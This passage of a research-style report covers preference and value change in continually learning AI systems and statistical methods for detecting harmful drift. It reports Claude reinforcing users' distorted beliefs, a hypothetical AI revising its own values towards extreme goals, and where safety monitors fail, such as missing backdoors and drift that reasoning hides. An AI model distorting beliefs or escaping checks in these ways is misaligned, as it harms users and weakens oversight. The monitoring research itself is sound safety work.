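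The researchers then split the participants at the median on both measures. Of the 404, 147 were stable in both their answers and their models, and 153 were unstable in both. Another 49 had stable answers but shifting models, and 55 had the reverse. AI models predicted the choices of the group unstable in both less accurately than those of the group stable in both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for a neural network trained on one person's answers, and 5 points higher for a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's. For the group unstable in both, the individual networks also got worse over time in three of four comparisons.

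Many of the participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. An AI system should follow that change if they had worked out what mattered most to them, but not if they had grown tired of comparing eight features at a time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which happened, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

Part of the apparent shift may come from the method. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of a person who never changed would still differ somewhat. The study also lasted about two weeks at most and asked laypeople about imaginary patients, so it cannot show how convictions change over years. It is still a useful baseline, because these people reversed themselves without an AI system trying to persuade them. A system that treats every reversal as a change of mind will learn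 a good deal of noise. And anyone who suspects that a system is changing its users' values has to show that those values changed more than they would have without it.

### Tests of a legitimate change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates changes that come from learning or reflection from what it calls genuine value change. Someone who stops wanting a medicine after reading about its side effects is better informed, so the later preference should count for more. When values change through drift or a transforming experience, the new values are no better informed than the old ones, so a developer needs some other reason to follow them.

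One test is endorsement on reflection. In Kanwal and Tran's version, a series of interactions passes if the person has little regret about it, judging by the preferences they hold at the end. Bob the believer would pass easily, and there are real cases like his. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality and often acted on it. One group of about 50 cases included users who came to believe in elaborate conspiracies. Some ended relationships or lost money, and most went on believing. By contrast, users who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Regret was therefore missing where Claude had affected the beliefs people would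 need to feel it.

A user's satisfaction at the time is also a poor guide to whether a change of mind should count. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. However, Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who recognized the distortion a month later. A stricter test would ask users again after a long break from the system. That would work for Bob, who reverts when the system stops, but not for someone whose change is permanent.

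Another test is whether the user consented in advance. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for people's wishes about how their own wants may change. A user might allow a system to push her to exercise but not to influence her politics. Derek is the hardest case for this test, because he would eagerly consent to becoming a poet and then hate the result. Binding consent also locks users into earlier choices. Alice's instruction to refuse all unhealthy food would still apply after her health had recovered. The paper accepts that a weak preference-change preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

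A third approach is to rule out manipulation. The same paper draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls influence manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, and on Colburn, who argues that unconscious influence violates autonomy because people cannot understand why they want what they want. But this test would miss most of the distortion that Sharma and colleagues found, which involved no trickery. Users asked Claude to confirm what they already suspected, it did, and they built on the answer. The test can also be too strict. People tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, often without noticing, and people don't usually consider the resulting tastes illegitimate.

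Kanwal and Tran would also forbid a system from increasing the factual errors in the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on. This rule would prohibit the conspiracy cases and allow Diana's trainer. It would miss an example from Sharma and colleagues, in which someone knows that a forest is ecologically important but, under subtle pressure from an AI assistant, comes to feel that economic needs should override protecting it. This value judgement is not really the person's own, but the rule doesn't apply because all their factual beliefs are correct.

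Finally, a developer could limit how much the system influences a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran compare how those preferences develop with the system to how they would develop under a baseline, such as minimal intervention, and cap both the total difference and the difference at any one step. Like KL divergence, this measures the size of a change and not whether it is for the better. A system that helped someone overcome an addiction could easily exceed the cap. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing preferences are themselves harmful.

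Each test fails on some cases, but the cases differ, so a developer could combine the tests. Suppose it required consent in advance, no loss of factual accuracy, and approval after a break. Diana's trainer would pass if she had signed up for it. Bob would never have consented, the conspiracy believers would fail on accuracy, and Derek's later misery would count against the assistant that encouraged him. The combination would also reject good changes that nobody foresaw, such as a new interest that a user discovers through an assistant. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, which would reduce the number of good changes rejected. The developer can usually take the user's word for a change of tone, but should not do so for a companion that someone talks to every day about their marriage.

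### A system that revises its own values

A learning system might also change its own mind about what matters. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn after release, discusses how this could happen through value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for recasting several values as instances of one simpler and broader value. Utilitarians, for example, start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to see them as special cases of maximising welfare.

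The essay gives several reasons why an AI agent might do something similar. Its goals can conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do, and it may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other. It may meet situations that its instructions don't cover. It may also change its picture of the world, for example by concluding that consciousness does not exist after having valued the welfare of conscious beings. Developers sometimes encourage reflection too. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which Claude endorses its core values after careful thought. An agent with a lasting memory can save its conclusions, and if many copies share that memory, they all inherit those conclusions.

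A sceptic could object that a system can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. According to the essay, planning already involves questioning and dropping subgoals, so the agent will have a habit of questioning goals, though this habit may not extend to its highest ones. The essay's case rests mostly on analogies with human philosophers, not on experiments with learning agents.

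There are good reasons to let a system revise its values to some extent. When its values conflict or give no answer in a new situation, it has to resolve the problem somehow. In people, the same process has led to changes that many now admire, such as moral concern for animals. Values that a system has examined may also be more robust than values it has only absorbed, which the essay takes to be Anthropic's view.

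The case against is that nobody can predict where the process will end. The belief that only suffering matters could, taken to an extreme, lead a system to favour killing everyone to end suffering. The system's own approval would be no safeguard, because once it has adopted new values, it will judge them by those same values, just as Bob the believer approves of becoming a believer.

The disagreement depends on whether careful reflection tends to lead AI systems towards values that people could accept. Nobody can yet show that it does, which is a reason to let a system reflect but not to let it adopt its conclusions unchecked. Anthropic allows for this in its constitution, where it asks to be told if Claude comes to disagree with something after genuine reflection. The developer could then treat a proposed revision like any other update and test it against the reference model. The developer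 has to see the revision to test it, so the essay recommends that agents reason and store memories in plain language. If the revision happens in the weights instead, the developer may not find out until the system starts to behave differently.

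## Concept drift and the tests that detect it

When a learning system's weights change, the developer has to infer the change from how the system behaves. But even a frozen model's failure rate varies as users ask different things and facts change. Statisticians had methods for telling real changes from ordinary variation long before chatbots existed, and researchers now apply them to deployed AI systems.

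### Changes in the inputs and in the correct answers

X is an input, such as a user's request, and Y is the correct output. P(X) describes how often each kind of request arrives. P(Y|X) describes which answer is correct for a given request.

For a chat assistant, P(X), the distribution of requests, changes every year when more people start asking about tax returns, but the right answer to each question stays the same. P(Y|X), the distribution of correct answers given a request, changes when the government raises a tax threshold, because the old answer to the same question is now wrong. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls a change in P(Y|X) real concept drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift. A monitor can detect a surge in tax questions from the requests alone, but it needs some information about what is correct to detect that an answer is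 out of date.

The mix of correct outputs can also change while the kinds of inputs that call for each output stay the same. Statisticians call this label shift. Suppose the correct output is a decision to help or refuse, and harmful requests grow from 1% to 3% of traffic. A model that refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests will answer three times as many of them, so harm increases even though the model has not drifted.

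When a system keeps learning after release, the model changes as well as the world. If its error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the cause could be harder questions, a new tax law or a bad update, and you can't tell which from the error rate alone.

### Three classic detectors

The best-known detectors need a stream of scores, such as 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, reasoned that a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more examples, so a significant rise suggests that the data have changed. Their Drift Detection Method has four steps:

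1. After i items, calculate the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Record p and s at the point where p + s is lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. Give a warning if p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, and start storing examples.
4. Declare drift if p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min, and train a new model on the stored examples.

Suppose the lowest point comes after 1,000 items, with an error rate p of 10%. The standard deviation s is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.0095. The warning comes when p + s reaches 0.119, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds 0.1285. If the true error rate then jumps to 20%, the alarm sounds after about 240 more items, because the first 1,000 still count towards the average. If the jump came after 10,000 items at 10%, the alarm would take about 640 more, because a longer good record delays it.

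On one artificial dataset in which the correct rule changed abruptly, the method cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have changed, it never flagged drift.

The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running total of how far each score x_t lies above the average so far, minus an allowance δ for changes too small to matter:

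m_T = Σ (x_t − average − δ).

For each item, the Page-Hinkley test subtracts the average error so far and a tolerance δ from the item's error, then adds the result to a running total, m_T. It raises an alarm when m_T rises more than a threshold λ above its lowest value. Suppose the error rate is 10%, δ = 0.05 and λ = 10. While nothing changes, each item lowers the total by 0.05 on average, so the total stays near its minimum. If the error rate jumps to 25% after a long record, each item adds about 0.10 and the alarm comes after roughly 100 items. If it rises to only 12%, the total still falls on average, and an alarm could take many thousands of items. Raising λ reduces false alarms but makes the test slower and more likely to miss a change.

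Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare programmers from guessing how quickly the data would change. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent scores and compares the older part with the newer part. The survey by Gama and colleagues gives the difference in averages that counts as a change as

ε_cut = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) ),

where |W| is the number of scores in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the sizes of the two parts, and δ is now a confidence setting. With the survey's suggested δ of 0.2 and a window of 1,000 scores split in half, the cut-off is about 10 percentage points. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the scores are stable and shrinks when they change.

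These methods suit learners that should adapt when their data changes. Retraining on the newest data is the right response to an outdated tax answer, but it can be wrong for a safety property. Suppose CodeBot's developer counted every user's objection to a refusal as an error. Many objections in a short time would trigger the Drift Detection Method, which would then train a new model on them. ADWIN has a related weakness because it discards the scores that recorded the system's earlier behavior. A safety monitor has to keep comparing the system with a fixed reference.

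### Testing whether a shift does harm

Many shifts need no response. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning system should ignore a shift unless it makes the model significantly worse. They start from a loss, a bounded score for how bad each output is, and call the average loss the risk. If R_S is the risk on the original data and R_T is the risk on the data in use, a shift is harmful when

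R_T > R_S + ε_tol,

where ε_tol is the rise that the developer will tolerate. This is the same comparison as the one that defines corrosive drift, with ε_tol as the margin. But nobody knows either risk exactly, so the test works with bounds:

1. Score the model on labelled examples from before release, and calculate an upper bound on R_S.
2. After each new labelled example, calculate a lower bound on R_T.
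3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound on R_T exceeds the upper bound on R_S plus ε_tol.

In one simulation with 1,000 examples from before release, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk, and the tolerance was 5 points. If the measured error rate was 10%, the alarm would sound only once the evidence showed a rate above 17.5%.

Step 2 needs a bound that stays reliable when the developer recalculates it as data come in. An ordinary 95% bound is reliable if the developer picks a sample size in advance and calculates the bound once. Recalculating it after every item adds another chance of error each time. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with a stream of zeros and ones whose true average was 0.6. They set the error limit at 10% and recalculated the bounds as the data came in. The ordinary bound's error rate soon exceeded the limit, while the error rate of their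 own bound stayed within it.

Their bounds are time-uniform, which means they limit the chance of ever being wrong, at any point in the stream. One way to build such a bound uses betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, item by item, that the risk is above the tolerated level. The tester sets the odds so that no strategy makes money on average if the risk is within that level. The gambler stops on reaching $20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average payout would exceed the $1 stake, which the odds rule out. The chance of ever reaching $20 by luck is therefore at most 5%, even if the developer checks after every item and can stop at any time.

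Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Moving the digit was the only distortion that consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm, although people would probably find it the easiest to ignore. On photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest was consistently harmful. How different the inputs look is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the change does.

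The test can be slow to detect a rise in risk in a system that has been in use for a long time. When the data keep changing, it tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low risk can mask a recent increase. Suppose a system handles the same number of requests each day and fails on 2% of them for a year, then on 12%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the average takes another 91 days to pass the 4% limit, and only then can the test start to gather evidence of a violation. Starting a new test at each update would avoid most of this delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every item and raising an alarm when any of them does. That procedure will eventually raise a false alarm, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ items, where δ is the chance of error allowed for each test.

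Small harms also take longer to detect. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the risk. This is a problem for detecting corrosive drift, which usually happens gradually.

### Language models have few labels and many possible answers

The test for harmful shift needs labels showing which outputs were wrong, at least for some items, though the labels can arrive late. For safety failures, such labels may not exist while the system is in use. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) addresses this by turning any available safety signal, such as a classifier's score, into an alarm rule with a guaranteed limit on either false alarms or missed detections. That rule is for stopping individual harmful answers as the model writes them, so it doesn't show whether such answers are becoming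 more common.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a deployed model's risk from a few true labels and many labels produced by another AI model. The method estimates the risk from the AI-produced labels, then corrects the estimate using the labelling model's errors on the items that have true labels. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the labelling model is poor.

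In one experiment, a monitor tracked a small language model as it answered questions from standard benchmarks, using one true label and 15 machine labels at each time step. At step 200, the questions were switched to ones the model could not answer. The average risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using true labels alone. False alarms stayed below the 15% target. Better labelling models shortened the average time to alarm, from 509 steps with the smallest model to 450 with GPT-4.1. Even with machine labels, about 3,500 questions went by between the risk passing the tolerated level and the alarm, on a task where every question had a known answer.

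Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so the developer has to choose what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff between narrow and broad measures. A narrow measure, such as how often medical notes mention a dose, quickly detects the change it targets but misses others. A broad measure of how the text has changed can detect more kinds of change but takes longer to do so.

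In their solution, the monitor learns how to bet. Before each new item arrives, it uses past items to guess what has changed, for example that the notes are getting longer. It then bets on that guess, comparing the new item with a calibration set of examples from before any change. Learning from the stream gives it no unfair advantage, because it makes each guess without seeing the new item or using the calibration set. On three real datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe (software that writes up medical visits), these monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same level of false alarms. A calibration set of 30 examples was enough to control false alarms in practice. When the change was narrow and easy to put into words, the fastest monitors used a language model to suggest what might have changed.

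This method detects any shift, including harmless ones. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic text, therefore runs several monitors. One tracks broad changes in language, which may be unrelated to safety, and another estimates whether the moderation model has become more likely to miss toxic content.

### Rare harms

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and an update doubles that rate. A team that reviews 1,000 random conversations a day would expect to find one case every ten days before the update and one every five days after it. In the first 100 days after the update, it would expect to find about 20 cases instead of 10.

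The test's bounds are also too coarse at this scale. If reviewers found no dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations before release, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 0.3%, or 30 times the true rate. A tolerance of 5 percentage points would be useless, because dangerous answers could become 500 times as common without exceeding it. Podkopaev and Ramdas also offer a version that tests for a relative increase, which suits rare harms better but still needs enough cases. Developers can get more cases by focusing reviews on suspicious conversations or asking the system a fixed set of dangerous questions, but the failure rate then no longer describes ordinary use.

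### When the system affects its own data

Another problem is that the successive items a chatbot handles depend on one another, whereas the guarantee from Podkopaev and Ramdas assumes that they are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that feedback and tool results enter later prompts. Xie recommends treating deployment as one continuing process, in which each prompt may depend on everything before it, and testing whether the system's behaviour has changed given that history.

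Feedback can also make the logs misleading. If CodeBot reliably refuses to write exploits, people who want exploits will go elsewhere, and harmful requests will become a smaller part of its traffic. If an update weakens those refusals, these people may come back and bring others, so P(X) changes because the model changed. A developer who saw only the increase in harmful requests might blame the users and miss the update that attracted them.

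Feedback also occurs within a single conversation, because the model reads its own earlier replies. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models 48 maths problems, one piece of information at a time. Keeping the model's earlier replies in view cut GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69%, and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. In a second experiment, models tracked budgets or stock over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, though the questions got no harder. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state prevented most of the loss.

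Şenol ran five detectors on these conversations, including the Drift Detection Method, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN. None gave a reliable early warning across models. Signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answer helped little, because a model that had made a mistake kept building on it consistently. Its logical coherence fell much less than its accuracy, and its repeated answers became more alike. Şenol attributes part of the failure to a shortage of data, since a single 100-turn conversation can reveal only very large drops. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, but this shortage would affect a monitor of any model.

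### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

A developer can avoid several of these problems by giving the reference model and the updated model the same prompts, so that changes in what users ask affect both equally. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built a betting test that does this in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Both models answer each prompt, and an automatic scorer rates both answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network then bets on how the two sets of scores differ. The test raises an alarm when the network's winnings show that the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance.

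Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training, saving ten altered versions of each. With a tolerance of zero and at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

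Llama 3's answers also became more toxic on average after training on each of five groups of ordinary language tasks. The most toxic of the five versions, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less. The test flagged all five at strict tolerances, and fewer as the tolerance rose.

Another of their experiments compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, and the test detected a difference in nearly every run after only 100 samples. That change was an improvement, but the test, like KL divergence, measures only the size of a change, so the developer also has to check whether the scores rose or fell. Richter and colleagues add that the test can miss a highly isolated change, such as a backdoor triggered only by a particular phrase, and that some important behaviours,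 including deception, still lack a reliable automatic scorer.

### After an alarm

If the test's assumptions hold, an alarm from a test for harmful shift is good evidence that the average score has worsened by more than the tolerance, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the failure rate rose from 2% in January to 7% in June. The developer can run the reference model on June's requests. If it fails on 6%, most of the increase came from the requests or from changes in what counts as correct. If it fails on 2%, the update is the likely cause. This comparison works best on the first request in each conversation, because later requests respond to what the updated model said. The developer should also regrade January's answers with the current scorer, in case the scorer has changed.

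If the reference model fails just as often, the system has not undergone corrosive drift, but its users still face more failures than before, so the developer still has to act. Xie lists responses including human review, switching to a fallback and suspending a single feature. Any of these is safer than automatically retraining on the data that set off the alarm.

Some of the changes that set off an alarm will be improvements. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems, measures the share of test requests on which two successive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or declining. A share above zero therefore only identifies requests for someone to inspect. Like a count of refusals, the measure also misses any change in the content of an answer.

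The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret than an alarm. The system may be safe, the monitor may have too little data, or nobody may have chosen to score the behaviour that changed. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses the shortage of data by testing two opposite claims at once, that the system has no failure modes and that the auditor will find one. The auditor can choose new cases based on earlier results and stop at any time. The system fails the audit if the evidence refutes the first claim and passes if it refutes the second. Until then, the result is inconclusive. In one experiment, the audit failed a language-model system that extracted patients' social circumstances from clinical notes.

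## Measuring changes in a model's dispositions

Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts can be inconclusive if there are too few prompts. A language model's output is partly random, so an unchanged model may refuse 98 of 100 dangerous requests on one run and 96 on the next. Before attributing a drop of that size to an update, the developer has to know how much the number of refusals varies between runs of the same model.

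### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose an update lowers a model's true refusal rate on dangerous requests from 98% to 96%, doubling the share it answers. To test for this change, the developer sends n prompts to each version and sets two requirements. If the rate hasn't changed, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time (the significance level). If the rate has fallen to 96%, the test should detect the fall 80% of the time (the power).

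The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference. Here it is

SE = √( (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / n ) = √(0.058 / n).

To meet both requirements, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 for the limit on false alarms plus 0.84 for the power. Solving 0.02 = 2.8 × SE gives n = 0.058 × (2.8 / 0.02)², or about 1,140 prompts per version. With only 100 prompts per version, the rate would have to fall to about 88% for the test to detect the change as reliably.

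This calculation assumes that each version gets its own random set of prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts usually makes the estimate more precise, because some dangerous requests are harder to recognise than others and neither version can get a harder set by chance. Let b be the share of prompts that only the reference model refuses, and c the share that only the updated model refuses. The fall in refusals is b − c, and its standard error is √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ).

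If the updated model answers every prompt the reference model answered plus another 2% of the prompts, then b is 0.02, c is zero, and about 385 prompts are enough. If 3% of prompts change from refusal to answer and 1% change the other way, the developer needs about 780. If the two versions fail independently of each other, pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed, which is again 1,140.

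Rewording existing questions is an easy way to get more prompts, but it adds less evidence than writing new ones, because a model that mishandles one wording will often mishandle the others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that this overlap multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so a comparison that would otherwise need 1,140 replies could need about 3,400. One widely used test for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, has only eight questions, so a researcher who collects thousands of replies still has a sample of only eight questions.

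Many published misalignment rates are also very low. A study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, so Kaplan considers most such measurements of a single model too imprecise to interpret.

### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan treats a behavioural test like a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, laboratory staff weigh the same object twice, check the reading against known weights, and state the smallest difference the scale can detect.

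The instrument has three sets of prompts, called batteries. The self-interest battery tests whether a model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. The oversight battery tests whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. These two batteries each have 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts. The third battery consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

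Another AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts the replies into categories. For self-interest, the categories are seeking the extra resource, declining it and hedging, and only declining counts as aligned. The aligned rate can therefore fall because the model hedges more or because it seeks the resource more often. Kaplan and an AI assistant reviewed a sample of 60 replies, and the classifier agreed with them on 96% of those that took a clear position.

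To measure how much the readings vary by chance, Kaplan had each model answer every prompt twice. The true difference between two samples from one model is zero, so any gap is noise. Across 40 configurations, the gap on self-interest was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval around the gap excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance.

The classifier contributed little of this noise. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the main comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' replies, so a developer who wants more precision should add questions before switching to a better classifier. The classifier also doesn't have to be more capable than the model under test. If it has the same biases when it scores both versions, they largely cancel out, although it will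 still miss a change that consists entirely of behavior it can't recognize.

The smallest drift that the instrument can detect with 80% power depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and its answers varied so little that 30 questions were enough to detect a drift of about 3 points. With the same questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a fall in refusals from 98% to 96% would almost certainly go undetected.

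### Known doses of harmful training

To calibrate the measurement, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Every version used the same questions and the same amount of training. Kaplan compared the results with the 0% version, which was trained only on correct advice, so that any difference came from the harmful content rather than from fine-tuning itself.

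That baseline works for an experiment but not for decisions about release. For Llama, the 0% version's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 points lower than the unmodified model's. A developer who used the 0% version as the reference model would miss that drop.

The table shows drift in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points, along with two other measures from the same models.

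| Harmful share of training data | Drift, Qwen with reasoning | Drift, Qwen without reasoning | Drift, Llama | Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen with reasoning | Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen without reasoning | Internal power-seeking reading, Qwen, as a share of its full shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% | 49% |
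| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

The 75% version of Qwen was indistinguishable from a model trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but with reasoning off it gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. A measurement of its internal activations had moved 71% of the way toward that of the fully harmful version. The training had changed the model, but reasoning before answering kept almost all of the change out of its answers.

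In a follow-up experiment on the 75% harmful version, a few sentences of reasoning (256 tokens) reduced drift from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points, even though most of those runs stopped before the model had finished reasoning. In the 100% harmful version, the same amount of reasoning removed only about half of the drift.

Kaplan also tried replacing the reasoning with filler. The first filler was a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, and most of the model's answers were then about the trip. Rows of dots or a repeated empty sentence worked better and cut drift at 75% harmful from 23 points to about 15, though the evidence for the filler effect is weaker.

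One might suspect that the model had reasoned its way to a bad intention and then hidden it. The transcripts don't support this, since misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies. Kaplan offers three other explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the way the model answers directly more than the way it answers after thinking.
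- Thinking may give the original safety training a chance to reassert itself.
- Reasoning makes every version more aligned, which leaves less room for differences to show. This can explain only part of a 30-point gap.

The filler result supports the idea that direct answers changed most, because even dots put the model into its reasoning mode. Real reasoning had a larger effect, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters too. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test this directly, but nobody has yet reported doing so for these models.

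The 75% version's behaviour is nearly unchanged when reasoning is left on. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and the drift would then appear without any further update. A developer should therefore measure each safety property in every reasoning setting that customers can choose.

### What a finding of no change rules out

A comparison may detect no drift because it was too small. Kaplan reports how large a drift could have gone undetected, using the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the 75% version with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is 2.9 points. For the 25% version with reasoning off, it ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound is 9.2. Neither result is statistically significant, but a developer who tolerates up to 5 points of drift could accept the first model and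 would have to collect more data on the second.

The bound applies only to the disposition and setting tested. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the overall aligned rate of the fully harmful version fell by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points, while the self-interest rate fell by about 18 points. This is another reason to set a separate limit for each safety property.

Small effects are uncertain because readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers, and most doses had only one training run. In the main experiments, when the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, Kaplan also discarded the reply and asked again, which probably hid some drift. None of these problems could produce a 30-point gap between two settings of the same weights. The bigger uncertainty is whether reasoning hides drift as thoroughly in much larger models.

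### Reading the model's internal state

The internal readings came from a method that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, developed to check a model during training. It uses activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a prompt. Researchers have found that many traits correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, are directions of this kind for character traits such as "evil". Nghiem and colleagues track seven at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The procedure has four steps:

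1. For each trait, write five instructions that express it and five that contradict it. Pair each with 30 questions and record the original model's activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the average of the contradicting set from the average of the expressing set. Scale the result to length one to get the trait's direction, d.
3. At each checkpoint during training, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations. The movement along the trait is (h_new − h_original) · d, where each h is an average.
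4. Feed the seven movements into a statistical model that predicts how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers. Flag it if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The researchers fitted the monitor on four training datasets and tested it on three others, with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used a single persona vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Monitoring the training loss, which developers usually watch during fine-tuning, missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

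The monitor gave advance warning in only 4 of 24 runs that became dangerous. In 16 it fired at the same checkpoint where the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold, and in the other 4 it fired later. Its main advantage is that reading activations on 115 prompts takes far less work than generating and judging answers at every checkpoint, so the developer can reserve the full behavioural test for the checkpoints that the monitor flags.

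When something keeps a change out of a model's answers, internal readings can reveal it much earlier. In Kaplan's experiment, the readings had made a fifth of their full shift when 25% of the training answers were harmful, while the model's answers with reasoning on did not shift until 90% were. But internal readings also respond to harmless changes. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without making the model less aligned on self-interest. That shift was about twice the additional shift caused by harmful answers.

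Combining several traits helps distinguish dangerous training from safe training. Nghiem and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same questions about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and one with safe ones. In two of the four model families, the safe training moved the model at least 65% as far as the dangerous training did. The pattern across all seven traits still separated the two kinds of training, with 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints missed and 0.9% of safe ones flagged.

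All of this requires access to the model's activations and frequent checkpoints, which outside evaluators of closed models don't usually have. Kaplan's results suggest that evaluators who can switch reasoning off could use the answers given without reasoning as a partial substitute, because those answers broadly followed the internal readings on both models.

The monitor also needs labelled examples of dangerous training, and it can fail when the model or its starting state changes. Its main version missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's data reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. A monitor fitted on a clean model also failed on runs that started from an already misaligned one, and refitting did not restore reliable detection. This is a serious weakness for systems that keep learning, because each update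 starts from the result of the last, so drift that the monitor misses once may make later drift harder to detect.

### Evaluating paths instead of versions

All of these methods compare two versions of a system. A system that learns separately for each customer could have thousands of versions at once, too many to test after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating the paths a system could take. Before release, evaluators would estimate which behavioural profiles the system can reach and how likely each one is. After release, they would forecast how a particular copy will change.

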